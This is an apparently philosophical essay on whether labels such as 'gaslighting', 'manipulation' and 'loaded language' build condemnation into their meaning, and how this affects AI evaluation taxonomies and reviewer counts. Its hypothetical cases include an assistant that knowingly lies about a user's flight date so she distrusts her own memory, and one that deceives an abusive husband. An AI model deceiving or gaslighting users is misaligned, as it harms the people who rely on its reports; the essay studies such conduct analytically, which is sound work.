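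Someone who rejects the sexual ethics behind "chaste" will usually avoid saying "Isolde is chaste". She will also avoid "Isolde isn't chaste", "Is Isolde chaste?" and "If Isolde is chaste, so is Tristan", although none of these claims that Isolde is chaste. Linguists say that content projects when a speaker may seem committed to it even though the expression sits inside a construction that normally cancels the expression's entailments (Tonhauser, Beaver and Degen, *How Projective is Projective Content?*, 2018). The same paper adds that some content projects more strongly than other content. The choice of construction may matter less. Experiments in *Projection variation* (2024) found little difference on average between negation, questions, "perhaps" and "if" clauses, but they tested 20 verbs and similar expressions that take a clause, not thick terms.

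Saying "The assistant wasn't gaslighting her" clears the assistant of blame for the particular reply, as it should, but still conveys disapproval of gaslighting as a practice. Because of that disapproval, someone who asks "Was it gaslighting her?" sounds worried, and "If it was gaslighting her, the company should apologise" makes sense without further explanation.

Matti Eklund offers a test of whether a speaker can use such a term without this disapproval. He imagines someone who complains that a carnival "just wasn't lewd" and hopes it will be lewd next year. This speaker is plainly not condemning lewdness. Someone could likewise complain that a comic roast had too little name-calling or that a campaign speech needed more loaded language, but a person who hoped for more gaslighting would sound malicious.

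| Label | "... and there was nothing bad about it" | Under "not", in a question, after "if" | "I hope there's more next year" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaslighting | Odd | Disapproval of the practice survives | Malicious, or a joke |
| Name-calling | Fine among friends, strained in a debate | Disapproval survives in talk about debates | Fine for a roast |
| Loaded language | Fine for a pamphlet, strained for a news report | Disapproval survives in talk about reporting | Fine for a speech |
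| Appeal to fear | Fine | None to survive | Fine |

Felka and Franzén argue that projection, which philosophers have often cited as evidence against the Semantic View, doesn't settle the matter. They build on an explanation by Brent Kyle. Suppose "lewd" means, in part, "bad for being sexually overt". Someone who sees nothing bad in sexual display must then think nobody is lewd. If she said "Perhaps Mick is lewd" or "If Mick is lewd, don't invite him", she would be treating something she has ruled out as possible. She therefore avoids these sentences even though the evaluation is part of their truth conditions.

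A simpler reason for caution about "gaslighting" in particular is that the word might sound negative only because nearly everybody hates what it describes. "There's no mould in the flat" sounds like good news, "Is there mould in the flat?" is a worried question, and it would be odd to hope for more mould next year. Yet badness isn't part of the meaning of "mould". People just dislike mould, and everyone knows they do. *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, by Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen, classes adjectives of this kind, such as "sunny", as value-associated, and distinguishes them from both evaluative words such as "courageous" and plain descriptive ones such as "narrow". "Gaslighting" might be value-associated too. "There's mould in the flat, and there's nothing bad about it" is silly but not contradictory, so it would help to know which way people hear the corresponding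 sentence about gaslighting.

### Experiments on cancelling the evaluation

In *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, Willemsen and Reuter (2021) tested whether people hear a contradiction when a speaker conveys something and then tries to take it back. In one sentence, the speaker said that Amy's behaviour was rude, "but by that I am not saying something negative" about it. Participants rated whether the speaker contradicted herself, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes). The study recruited 868 English speakers online and analysed answers from 779, excluding those who failed a short training round on what "contradict" means.

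Participants saw twelve thick adjectives, six negative and six positive, applied either to behaviour or to character. For comparison, other groups rated attempts to cancel conversational implicatures (saying "Zoe ate some of the cookies" without meaning that she left any) and entailments (saying "This is a couch" without meaning that it is furniture).

| What the speaker tried to take back | Mean rating (1 to 9) |
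|---|---|
| An entailment | 7.33 |
| The evaluation in a negative thick term, behaviour / character | 7.29 / 7.21 |
| The evaluation in a positive thick term, behaviour / character | 5.98 / 6.22 |
| A conversational implicature that holds across contexts | 3.04 |
| A conversational implicature specific to one context | 2.70 |

The negative terms were statistically indistinguishable from the entailments. This is strong evidence against the idea that "rude" conveys criticism the way "I have to work" conveys a refusal. Willemsen and Reuter think their results favour the Semantic View, but they accept that a presupposition or a conventional implicature might be just as hard to cancel.

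They had not expected philosophers of any school to predict the gap between positive and negative terms. One social explanation they consider is that a false accusation does more damage than unearned praise, so people may be less willing to excuse a speaker who uses a negative word, and may express this by calling her inconsistent. If so, part of the high rating for negative terms reflects social norms more than the meaning of the words. *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference* (Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the gap arises because positive terms also have a deflated use, in which a speaker can convincingly claim to be neutral. This use is limited to positive terms, so the proposal would not help anyone who wants to use a condemning label neutrally.

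"Manipulative", one of the six negative adjectives, scored 6.93 for behaviour and 6.99 for character, a little below the average for the group and well below "cruel", at 8.05 and 7.88. It still scored higher than one of the entailments, a sentence about a lake, which scored 6.10. So people hear something close to a contradiction when a speaker calls behaviour manipulative and then denies having said anything negative.

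"Something negative" is a weak verdict, however. The later study *Wrongful discrimination* (Willemsen, Degn and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the strength of the verdict matters. In its main experiment, 1,256 participants used the same scale to rate statements about a company's policy or a person's behaviour. For some participants, the speaker added "but it is not morally wrong". For others, she denied saying anything negative and said she was speaking neutrally.

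| Words | "Not morally wrong" | "Not saying something negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair, disrespectful, offensive | 3.81 | 6.94 |
| Discriminatory | 6.00 | 6.16 |
| Racist, sexist, homophobic | 7.23 | 6.26 |
| Selective | 2.46 | 2.56 |
| Unexpected, new, common | 1.80 | 1.90 |

People rejected the claim that "unfair" could be neutral, but most saw little contradiction in calling something unfair and not morally wrong. They resisted both the claim that "racist" could be neutral and the idea that something could be racist and not morally wrong. A thick term can therefore commit a speaker to criticism without a moral verdict, and terms differ in what they commit her to.

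The comparison is less clean because the two additions differ in more than strength. "It is not morally wrong" is about the policy, while "I am not saying something negative" is about the speaker. "Not morally wrong" can also mean only "not wrong overall". A participant who thinks an unfair policy can be justified overall may have accepted the sentence for that reason, while still believing that unfairness always counts morally against a policy. The low figure for "unfair" is therefore compatible with the word conveying a pro tanto wrong.

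Willemsen and colleagues conclude that "discrimination is wrongful" is a tautology, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a rating of 6.00, only a point above the middle of the scale. In an earlier experiment with 1,019 people, calling behaviour discriminatory but not morally wrong was rated 5.05, almost exactly in the middle.

Neither study tested "gaslighting", "name-calling" or "loaded language". The results for "manipulative" are the closest evidence, but the researchers never paired that word with "not morally wrong". The experiments also lacked a control like "mould", a descriptive word for something people dislike. Without one, it is hard to say how much of a high rating comes from the word's meaning and how much from the oddness of not minding the thing it describes. Testing the taxonomy labels with both additions and such a control would be a small, inexpensive experiment.

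### Gaslighting

Of the labels considered here, "gaslighting" has the best claim to include condemnation in its meaning, but the clearest evidence for this is hard to get. With "chaste" or "blasphemous", philosophers can study people who reject the evaluation. Oscar Wilde, asked whether a story was blasphemous, said that it was not a word of his. Hardly anyone takes that attitude to "gaslighting", because hardly anyone defends making people distrust their own minds. It is therefore hard to tell from usage whether the condemnation is part of the word's meaning or just an opinion that almost everyone shares.

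Both the Semantic View and Väyrynen's alternative imply that readers of a results table will take the labels as accusations, but they differ over which boxes are marked correctly. In his 2009 paper, Väyrynen distinguishes several kinds of disagreement behind sentences like "Brad and Janet aren't chaste". A speaker may think they have been sleeping together, that chastity requires more than abstinence, or that abstinence is nothing to praise. Reviewers who leave the gaslighting box blank can differ in the same ways. One says the user really did give the other date. Another says a single remark isn't enough. A third agrees that the assistant set out to make the user doubt herself, but sees no harm in it.

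On the Semantic View, all three reviewers have given a relevant reason for leaving the box blank. On Väyrynen's view, the reviewer who sees no harm in it should have ticked the box and added a comment. English usage doesn't settle which to do, so a developer who wants a consistent count has to tell reviewers. On either view, the labels convey a verdict weaker than "wrong all things considered", as the courier and guard examples show.

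### Name-calling

In a friendly setting, "name-calling" is easier to use without condemning anyone. Friends who trade insults at a stag party are literally calling each other names, which fits Väyrynen's account better than the Semantic View. When the term describes a debate, the disapproval seems to come partly from what people expect of debates. An annotator who applies the label to a political speech suggests that the speaker did something wrong, but she can withdraw that suggestion and keep the label.

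People accused of name-calling often reply, "It isn't name-calling if it's true." A senator might say this after calling a convicted colleague a crook. If name-calling were just the use of insulting labels, the truth of the insult would be irrelevant. She seems to think the term excludes deserved insults. On that reading, the description of name-calling includes an evaluation, that the insult is unfair, just as Elstein and Hurka's account of courage includes the evaluation that the goals are worthwhile. Her critics would probably answer that "crook" is name-calling even when it's true. Ordinary usage doesn't clearly favour either side, so two annotators with no further instructions could reasonably disagree about the senator.

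The evaluation in the label is also easy to confuse with the one in the passage. Felka and Franzén argue that someone who calls a man an idiot makes a negative evaluation part of what she asserts. An annotator who marks her sentence as name-calling reports that evaluation without endorsing it. The annotator may still think the man is an idiot, and even that the speaker was right to say so.

### Loaded language

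Blackburn uses the label "loaded" neutrally for thick terms. He means that people use words like "courageous" to evaluate as well as to describe, not that praising a firefighter's courage is manipulative. The 2019 propaganda definition (words with strong emotional implications, positive or negative) is also neutral, so an annotator who follows it makes no claim about whether the wording was bad.

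But "loaded" also has a critical use, which another of Felka and Franzén's tests helps to bring out. "I find him generous" is good English, while "I find this dish vegetarian" isn't, because whether a dish contains meat isn't a matter of how it strikes someone. Following the linguist Oswald Ducrot, they argue that "I find" accepts an evaluative word only if the evaluation is part of what the speaker asserts. "I find his language loaded" passes. (The test works badly with nouns in English, so it gives no clear result for gaslighting or name-calling.)

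An observation by the linguist Christopher Kennedy, which Felka and Franzén also discuss, explains this better than the view that "loaded" is evaluative. "This piece of cake is heavy" can report a weight, but "I find this piece of cake heavy" means something more like "too heavy for my taste". Likewise, "loaded" can mean that a text contains emotionally charged words, or that it is more charged than it ought to be. Felka and Franzén admit that they have no decisive argument against a rival explanation, that "I find" only requires a word to be vague. Either way, the two uses of "loaded" are easy to tell apart in practice, since someone can agree that a funeral speech contains emotionally charged words but deny that it is more charged than it ought to be.

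Annotators and readers may therefore use the label differently. Annotators follow the definition and count charged words. Readers expect reporters to be neutral, so they take a count of loaded language in news articles as a count of faults. They may be right about many of the passages, but they are relying on a standard for journalism that the annotators never applied.

### Appeal to fear

"Appeal to fear" passes every test for a descriptive label. Logic textbooks list it as a fallacy, so a reader who learned it from one may hear a criticism, but the criticism comes from that classification rather than from the meaning of the phrase.

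Whether a label expresses condemnation can change over time. In a historical collection of American texts, Willemsen and colleagues found that the adjectives before "discrimination" in the early nineteenth century were mostly approving. In 1846 a reviewer could praise a writer for his "nice discrimination". From the 1860s, people who objected wrote "unjust discrimination" or "unfair discrimination". These phrases became less common from the 1930s, and Willemsen and colleagues think this was because the noun had come to express disapproval by itself. "Appeal to fear" hasn't reached that stage. A critic of an advert still has to call it a cynical or irresponsible appeal to fear, whereas "unfair gaslighting" already sounds redundant.

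## Must influence be wrong to count as manipulation or gaslighting?

"Manipulative" is normally a criticism. A researcher can build that criticism into her definition of "manipulation", or she can leave it out and ask separately whether manipulation is wrong. Philosophers have tried both approaches with "manipulation" and, more recently, with "gaslighting". AI researchers have borrowed from them, and the definitions they choose affect what a developer has to check before reporting that a model manipulates people.

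### Moralised and non-moralised definitions

Under a moralised definition, a term applies only to conduct that is wrong or has some other moral failing. The simplest one that Noggle considers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines manipulation as "wrongful influence", perhaps with coercion excluded. The philosopher Allen Wood compares such definitions with defining murder as wrongful homicide. Just as a soldier who lawfully kills an enemy hasn't murdered him, someone who influences another person permissibly, however slyly, hasn't manipulated her on the simple definition.

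Wood prefers a non-moralised definition. He thinks moral argument should identify facts that give us good reasons to condemn or approve of something, and that "manipulation", "coercion" and "exploitation" are more useful as names for such facts. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls his account of coercion and manipulation victim-focused, because he explains both by their effects on a person's freedom and rational capacities. We can investigate those effects before deciding whether anybody acted wrongly. Gregory Whitfield also defines his subject without moral terms in *On the concept of political manipulation*, for a similar reason. He thinks we can't begin to judge the place of manipulation in politics until we understand what it is.

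Non-moralised definitions also make it easier to describe justified manipulation. Noggle imagines an FBI interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Most people would say that he manipulates her and is right to do so, which is a contradiction if manipulation is by definition wrong all things considered. A weaker moralised definition could require only that manipulation be pro tanto wrong, and the interrogator's trick might well meet that requirement. But that definition implies that a footballer who feints left and runs right isn't manipulating the defender, since a feint isn't even pro tanto wrong.

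Someone who uses a non-moralised definition can distinguish the interrogator from the footballer by holding that manipulation is prima facie wrong, meaning that we should presume it wrong until something defeats the presumption. The rules of football defeat it completely. In the interrogator's case, the presumption may stand but the lives at stake outweigh the wrong, in which case he should still choose an equally effective method that doesn't manipulate, if he has one. Noggle attributes a view along these lines to the philosopher Marcia Baron.

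One argument for a moralised definition is that many neutral definitions include too many kinds of influence. If manipulation is any influence that doesn't work through reasons, then a man who wears a good suit to a job interview manipulates the panel, because one day's clothes are poor evidence of what he is like at work. A defender of the neutral definition can call this harmless manipulation, but Noggle replies that we still want to know what distinguishes the immoral cases from the rest.

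Moral facts also seem to affect which cases people would call manipulation. Noggle lists ten tactics that one could reasonably call manipulative, including making someone feel guilty about what she prefers to do. He adds that this may not be manipulative if what she prefers to do is seriously immoral. Wood would have to explain why the morality of her plan matters to a question about her rational capacities. Wood could perhaps reply that guilt about a bad plan is a response to a real reason against it.

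That reply suggests a compromise. A definition can name a feature that we have independent grounds to object to, such as deception or interference with a person's reasoning. Noggle distinguishes definitions of this kind from "fully" moralised ones, which he says most philosophers avoid. This suits a taxonomy fairly well, since annotators can look for deception and leave the question of whether it is wrong to a separate argument.

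On Sophie Gibert's view, as Noggle describes it, manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. In an abstract that Soziopolis (2023) reproduced, she reports that most philosophers instead think one can state what makes wrongful manipulation wrong in non-moral terms, without mentioning any other wrong. If she is right, an auditor who establishes that a reply was manipulative still has to find a right it infringed to show that it was wrong.

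### Frightening pictures on cigarette packets

Suppose a smoker who already knows that smoking causes cancer quits because a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet frightens him. The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby used images like this as an example of non-rational influence that isn't obviously manipulative. The health ministry means well and the smoker benefits, so we can use the case to check whether a definition of manipulation includes influence with good intentions and good results.

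On Wood's approach, the photograph is manipulative only if it interferes with the smoker's freedom or his ability to reason. Whether it does is partly a question for psychologists. He probably reasons better than before if the photograph makes him attend to a danger he had avoided thinking about, and worse if it makes him panic.

"Better" and "worse" are evaluative words too, but the evaluation needn't be moral. In 1996, Noggle proposed defining manipulative action as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. A false belief falls short, as does an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. Fear of lung cancer suits a heavy smoker's situation, so under this definition the photograph doesn't count as manipulation. An annotator using the definition has to judge how much fear the danger warrants, which she can do without asking whether the ministry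 behaved well.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. The smoker can see the photograph and can guess why it is there, so on their account the ministry doesn't manipulate him. But suppose a surgeon tells a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate because he knows that "10% of patients die" would put her off. She is unlikely to notice the effect of the wording, so the surgeon probably does manipulate her, even if the operation is the right choice. The ministry and the surgeon both mean well, but they differ in how easily the target could notice the influence.

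The view that manipulation is hidden influence has more trouble with nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips. A parent whose teenager has asked for a new phone every day for a month knows that the teenager is trying to wear them down. Noggle considers these tactics clear cases of manipulation, so he doubts that manipulation can be defined as hidden influence.

*Manipulativeness* (Baron, 2003) treats manipulativeness as a vice in the person who influences others, on Aristotle's model, in which a virtue lies between two extremes. The manipulative person goes wrong about how far, how, when and for what ends to influence other people. The person at the other extreme won't offer useful advice, or lets a drunken guest drive home. A ministry that knew the photographs would save lives but left them off the packets might be closer to that second vice.

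Baron's approach requires a moral judgement about how much influence is too much, but the judgement concerns character, since she says her subject is the trait of manipulativeness and not manipulation itself. A person without this vice might manipulate someone once, for a good reason. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, thinks people typically understand "manipulation" in a highly moralised way because they regard manipulativeness as a bad trait. If so, people condemn individual acts of manipulation partly because they disapprove of the sort of person who habitually manipulates others.

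The vice is also not unique to manipulation. Someone who keeps offering sound arguments to a friend after she has asked him to stop is overdoing his influence, as Noggle observes, but he isn't manipulating her. A taxonomy that labeled every excess of influence as manipulative would include a chatbot that recommends a pension for the fifth time.

### Gaslighting with and without an aim

Noggle describes gaslighting as making someone doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on the influencer's advice. This description contains no word of criticism. A man with early dementia might insist that he has taken his pills when the full box shows that he hasn't. If his daughter persuades him to stop trusting his memory about medicine and ask her instead, her behaviour seems to fit the description, but few people would call it gaslighting. Either the description is too broad or influence must meet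 a further condition to count as gaslighting.

Kate Abramson's article *Turning Up the Lights on Gaslighting* (2014) defines gaslighting by the gaslighter's aim. He tries, consciously or not, to make someone feel that her reactions, memories or beliefs are groundless, to the point where she may seem crazy, and he wants to put his own view beyond dispute. The daughter isn't gaslighting her father, because she wants him to take his pills and would be delighted if he proved her wrong about the box. Abramson's definition gives this result without including the word "wrong", although it is hard to imagine anyone pursuing the gaslighter's aim innocently.

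Bagnoli (2023), in *Normative Isolation*, holds that the constitutive aim of gaslighting is domination, which is a more openly bad aim, and that gaslighting succeeds when the victim acquiesces because she has lost her self-respect. The daughter is not gaslighting on this account either. An annotator who adopted either account would need evidence of the speaker's aim, which a single chatbot reply rarely provides.

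Even among people, the aim can be hard to establish. Abramson quotes a woman who left one field of philosophy after many small incidents that made her feel ostracised because of her gender. When she described this to fellow graduate students, they asked for examples, then went through each one to show that she had misinterpreted it or overreacted. The students may have wanted to silence her, or they may equally have thought they were being careful, as philosophy students are taught to be.

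The students' aims matter less on Podosky's (2020) account in *Gaslighting, First- and Second-Order*. In first-order gaslighting, people disagree about whether a shared concept applies to something, and the speaker's words are apt to make the hearer doubt her ability to interpret the world, but not the concept itself. In second-order gaslighting, they disagree about which concept to use, and the hearer comes to doubt her interpretation because she doubts her concepts. Podosky thinks many second-order cases are unintentional, since their occurrence often depends on contingent facts about the environment.

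Suppose a user tells an assistant that her manager harassed her. If the assistant replies that his remarks were merely friendly, she and the assistant disagree about whether "harassment" applies. If it replies that "harassment" is an unhelpful way to think about offices and suggests "friction" instead, they disagree about which concept to use. Either reply could make her doubt herself, whatever caused the assistant to give it. How likely this is depends partly on how much she trusts the assistant.

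The conditions in Podosky's abstract do not include wrongness, and he discusses the injustices of second-order gaslighting separately. Those conditions alone might also cover a good teacher. A student who learns that her concept of race has no basis in biology may well doubt some of her past interpretations, and be right to do so. To exclude the teacher, the definition would have to require either that the doubt is unwarranted or that the student suffers an injustice, and the second requirement would make the definition a moral one.

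In *Dilemmatic Gaslighting*, Kirk-Giannini identifies gaslighting by a dilemma and the harm associated with it. The victim has to choose between rejecting what the gaslighter tells her and doubting her own basic competence in some area. He contrasts this with dictionary definitions that focus on the villain's manipulation of his wife in *Gas Light*. The harm seems to distinguish the wife in the play from the father with dementia, who faces the same choice but learns something true about his failing mind instead of losing confidence in a sound one.

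### When nobody knows what the system intended

If gaslighting requires an aim like the one Abramson describes, the honest mistake in version B of the flight example is not gaslighting. The lie in version C may not be either, because an assistant can want a user to rely on it without wanting to put its view beyond dispute. On Kirk-Giannini's account, purpose doesn't matter and B and C get the same label, so a reader of the log needn't tell them apart. One disputed date probably doesn't threaten a person's basic competence. If the assistant contradicted the user about dates every week, the label would be more plausible, even if every contradiction were a mistake.

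Noggle describes a similar difficulty with manipulation. An algorithm that tries different notifications and layouts and keeps those that make people buy more may settle on methods we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One can drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, or keep it and deny that the algorithm manipulates anyone. Some philosophers say that only people manipulate in the full sense, and that technology manipulates in a looser sense or exerts "manipulation-like" influence. Another option is to blame designers who took too little care over how their system would influence users.

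Baron's later work also allows manipulation without an intention to mislead, arguing that it is enough to aim at getting someone to do what one wants while being reckless about how. Michael Klenk goes further in one account that Noggle discusses, where manipulators disregard whether their method reveals reasons to the target. This account could cover version B. The log contains the correct date, and an assistant that insists on the 12th without checking the log shows no regard for whether the user has reason to believe that date.

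A moralised definition also need not require intention. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk 2022) argues that an injustice explains manipulated behaviour, and that technology can manipulate us because such injustices need not involve anyone's intentions. An auditor using this definition doesn't have to establish what a machine intends, but does have to decide what counts as an injustice, which may be harder.

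### Four definitions from AI research

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) takes its account of manipulation largely from an earlier version of Noggle's entry. Noggle sorts most theories into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and the paper's definition requires at least one of the three. A language agent's communication is manipulative if the human responds in a way that benefits the agent because the communication bypassed their rational deliberation, because they adopted a faulty mental state, or because the agent would penalize them for refusing.

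They left out intent, which they considered unnecessary for calling a system's behaviour manipulative. The requirement of benefit partly fills the role of intent, because it helps separate systematic manipulation from error. Developers often know what objective they trained a model on, so they can ask whether the human's response served that objective. In the flight example, they would ask whether training rewarded the model for winning arguments with users.

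Kenton and colleagues accept that their definition of manipulation includes images of the dangers of smoking, stories that play on the emotions, and jokes that depend on a brief false belief. They would rather know about all such behaviour, even when it benefits the human, and they take no position on whether manipulation is always wrong. This is sensible for a tool that alerts developers to possible trouble, but a reader who saw only the number of alerts could easily mistake a system that tells good stories for a dangerous one.

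In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe incentives, intent, covertness and harm as four elements that a definition of manipulation might include. They think covertness is probably necessary, because influence that a person knows about is persuasion if they assent to it and coercion if they don't. On that view, a teenager who wants a phone is coercing his parents if they know he is trying to influence them and don't assent to it.

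They discuss intent without claiming that AI systems have minds. In their sense, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They admit that researchers don't agree on how to measure this. But a definition of manipulation that omits intent may include something that a system did once, by chance, while trying out actions during training.

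Requiring harm raises a different problem. Carroll and colleagues mention one proposal on which an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. To apply this to a system that recommends news, one has to know how a reader's views would have developed without the system, for example whether she would have drifted to the left or become more extreme. Someone then has to decide whether the system changed her views for the worse, which Carroll and colleagues expect to be politically fraught. But a definition that leaves harm out can be too broad. Some researchers count all intentional influence as manipulation, and by that definition a program that chooses maths exercises to improve a pupil's understanding manipulates her beliefs.

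Kenton and colleagues presented the three routes in their 2021 definition (bypassed deliberation, faulty mental states and pressure) as covering behaviour that might do the human no harm. Two years later, Carroll and colleagues described the same routes as "specific notions of harm". So specialists can read even a carefully neutral definition as a list of harms.

El-Sayed and colleagues use something like the compromise described earlier. A manipulative output must be likely to shape what users believe, prefer or do, and it must exploit cognitive biases and heuristics or misrepresent information. It must do so in ways likely to "subvert or degrade" the autonomy, quality or integrity of users' decision-making. They quote Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's requirement that manipulation be intentional and covert, but their own definition includes neither condition.

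The last condition describes damage that most people would object to, but the claim that such damage is pro tanto wrong is a separate moral premise. The word "exploiting" is less clear. El-Sayed and colleagues say manipulation works by "exploiting" biases, but they also define "exploitation", a separate form of influence, as "unjustly taking advantage" of someone's circumstances. If the verb has the same meaning, annotators have to find an injustice before they find manipulation. More probably, it just means "making use of".

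Akbulut and colleagues build on that definition but require that the influencer "deliberately" circumvent or depreciate the target's capacity to reason. They say they use "manipulation" and "harmful manipulation" interchangeably. They attribute a process harm to all manipulation, which is supposed to follow from this description and a moral premise about respect for autonomy, so their definition needn't be fully moralised. But "harmful" is then redundant, and readers of the phrase "harmful manipulation" will naturally assume the researchers have set aside a harmless kind.

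The four definitions give different results for a chatbot that frightens a smoker into quitting with a vivid but accurate account of lung cancer.

| Definition | Is intent required? | Is harm or damage required? | Does the frightening account count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | No, but the response must benefit the agent | No | It can, even if it does only good |
| Carroll and colleagues | Possibly | Possibly | It depends on which elements one includes |
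| El-Sayed and colleagues | No | Likely damage to autonomy or decision-making | Only if it is likely to do such damage |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Yes | Process harm always follows | Only if it deliberately circumvents his reasoning, and it is then harmful even though he quits |

### How a heading condemns an entry

Annotators usually work from the entries in a list, but the general definition of manipulation is attached to the heading above them. An entry can therefore be classed as manipulative even when its own wording doesn't support that judgment, as happened with loaded language under the heading "manipulative wording". The appeal to guilt is a good example because it appears in several of the lists under different names.

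Suppose a father tells an assistant that he plans to skip his daughter's school concert to watch a football match, and the assistant answers, "She'll be looking for you in the audience." This reply matches a tactic on Noggle's list, making someone feel guilty for preferring a course of action. The description includes nothing about unfairness, falsehood or excess, though Noggle warns that some tactics on the list may not qualify as manipulation once we know the details.

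Kenton and colleagues adapt the entry for language agents and call it guilt-tripping, which sounds worse. They repeat the warning that wider context may be necessary. They also don't claim that manipulation is always wrong, so an assistant whose behavior fits an entry on their list hasn't necessarily done anything wrong.

Akbulut and colleagues list appeals to guilt among eight manipulative cues and use the frequency of these cues as a proxy for process harm. The assistant's sentence appeals to guilt, but it would be manipulation under their definition only if the assistant deliberately circumvented or depreciated the father's capacity to reason. The sentence may do the reverse, by reminding him of a true and relevant fact that he had neglected. A judge that looks only for appeals to guilt counts the reply as a manipulative cue, and therefore toward the measure of harm, without having to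 determine whether it meets the definition.

One could read the heading as a restriction, so that only manipulative appeals to guilt count. The judge would then have to apply both the general definition and the entry to each reply. One could also read the heading as a claim that appeals to guilt are manipulative. That claim needs an argument, and the father's case is some evidence against it. Akbulut and colleagues can fairly answer that a proxy may be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. That supports using the rate as a rough indicator over thousands of replies, but it doesn't justify saying that this reply harmed the father.

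A heading can also imply that an entry is acceptable. The 2026 list by Wei and colleagues places the use of guilt among its "aligned" strategies, so a developer who followed it would classify the assistant's reply as legitimate persuasion. The developer would also classify a crueller reply this way, such as "She'll remember this when you're old and alone", because the entry's only criterion is the use of guilt.

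## When is it circular to argue from the label to the verdict?

A developer who blocks a reply as gaslighting usually relies on the argument that the reply is gaslighting, gaslighting is wrong, and so the reply is wrong. The wording stays the same, but a reviewer's definition of gaslighting determines what she has to find out before she can assert the first premise, and whether the argument gives anyone a reason to accept its conclusion.

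### Four versions of the argument

Suppose a score sheet defines gaslighting as wrongfully making someone distrust her own memory. In version C of the flight example, the assistant knows the user said the 9th but lies about the date so that she will trust it over her own memory. A reviewer has to decide that the lie was wrong before she can apply the label, so it would be circular to cite the label as support for that verdict. She presumably bases the verdict on what the assistant knew and why it lied, and those facts do support it.

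A manager who trusts the reviewer can still learn that the reply was wrong from a ticked "gaslighting" box, much as he could learn that a bridge is unsafe from a surveyor's one-word report. But if he asks the reviewer why the reply was wrong, "because it's gaslighting" doesn't give him a reason.

Now suppose the sheet defines gaslighting as telling someone a known falsehood about what she said, in order to make her distrust her memory. Version C meets this definition, while versions A (the user did say the 12th) and B (the assistant is honestly mistaken) don't. To apply the label, the reviewer needs evidence about the log and the assistant's purpose, but she doesn't need a moral view. She then adds the moral premise that doing this to someone is wrong. She can defend it on the grounds that the lie deceives the user about the date and also weakens the memory the user would rely on to catch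 the next lie. A colleague who thinks only consequences matter might reject this premise if the user caught her flight anyway, but he can still agree that the reply was gaslighting. The argument therefore isn't circular. It is valid, and it succeeds if both premises are true.

A broader description would be easier to apply, but the behavior it covers would be harder to condemn. Anyone with the log can check whether a reply contradicts the user's account of what she said. However, version A also contradicts her account, and nobody could defend the claim that correcting a user is always wrong.

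An argument from the label to the verdict equivocates if it uses a broad definition to count cases and a narrower one to condemn them. Suppose annotators tick "gaslighting" whenever the assistant contradicts the user's account, so the honest mistake in version B gets a tick. A newspaper publishes the total, and its readers conclude that the assistant mistreats people. "This reply is gaslighting" is true in the annotators' sense and "gaslighting is wrong" is true in the readers' sense, but no single sense makes both true. The argument equivocates even if no one person made the mistake. Substituting the annotators' definition into both premises exposes the problem, because the second becomes "contradicting a user's account is wrong", which is plainly false.

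Even when the label keeps one meaning, it may support a weaker verdict than the one a reviewer wants. In a changed version of the story, the person typing is the user's violent husband, who has taken her phone and wants to be at the airport when she leaves him. The assistant realises this and tells him that the flight is on the 12th and that he may be misremembering. Under the narrow definition the assistant is gaslighting him, and one can hold that this counts against the reply even though it was probably the right one to give. The label supports "pro tanto wrong", and a reviewer who wants to conclude "wrong all things considered" must also argue that nothing outweighs the wrong. The reviewer could do that in a sentence for the original version C, because the assistant had no good reason to lie, but doing it for a total of several hundred replies requires looking at what else was at stake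 in them.

### Bentham and Stevenson on words that include a verdict

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham criticized arguments of this kind in a list of political fallacies published in English in 1824. To beg the question is to assume the point in dispute, as when someone explains that opium causes sleep because it is "soporiferous" (sleep-inducing). Bentham thought people could do this most effectively, and with the least risk of detection, by using a single word, which he called a question-begging appellative. Some words for motives and conduct are neutral ("desire", "habit"), some are eulogistic, or approving ("industry", "piety"), and some are dyslogistic, or disapproving ("lust", "avarice"). He argued that a speaker who uses a dyslogistic word also implies that the thing deserves disapproval, which is commonly the claim that needs proof.

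One of his examples is "innovation", which in his day meant something both new and bad. A politician who wants to defeat an improvement calls it an innovation. If anyone objects, he can defend the label by appealing to the word's original meaning, something new, since nobody denies that the measure is new. His trick is therefore an equivocation as well as a circular argument. A researcher whose finding of gaslighting is challenged could similarly defend it by pointing out that the assistant contradicted the user.

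Bentham considered such a word fallacious only where the disapproval it implies is undeserved. By that standard, calling version C gaslighting is not a fallacy if the assistant did something wrong. But an argument can be circular even if its conclusion is true, and the label would still give someone who doubted the verdict no reason to accept it.

In a 1938 article, the philosopher Charles Stevenson described what he called persuasive definitions, which give a familiar word a new descriptive meaning but keep its emotional force. CNRS's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition* retells his example of two people discussing a friend. One says the friend lacks culture because he has little education and few literary references. The other replies that he has imagination, sensitivity and originality, and is therefore a man of deep culture. The second speaker keeps the praise in "culture" but applies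 it to the qualities the friend happens to have.

A score sheet that extends "gaslighting" to honest mistakes transfers the word's blame to them in much the same way, whether or not its compilers intend this. Stevenson also described the reverse, a "persuasive quasi-definition", which changes a word's emotional force but not its descriptive meaning. Classifying loaded language as "manipulative wording" comes close to this.

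Aberdein (1998), in *Persuasive Definition*, thinks people can legitimately redefine a condemning word. His example is a remark attributed to Gandhi that a win counts as a victory only if the defeated person doesn't hate the victor. Aberdein requires the speaker to make clear which theory the new definition comes from and to justify it. If an argument depends on the new meaning, the speaker must also explain why they use the old word for it instead of coining a new one.

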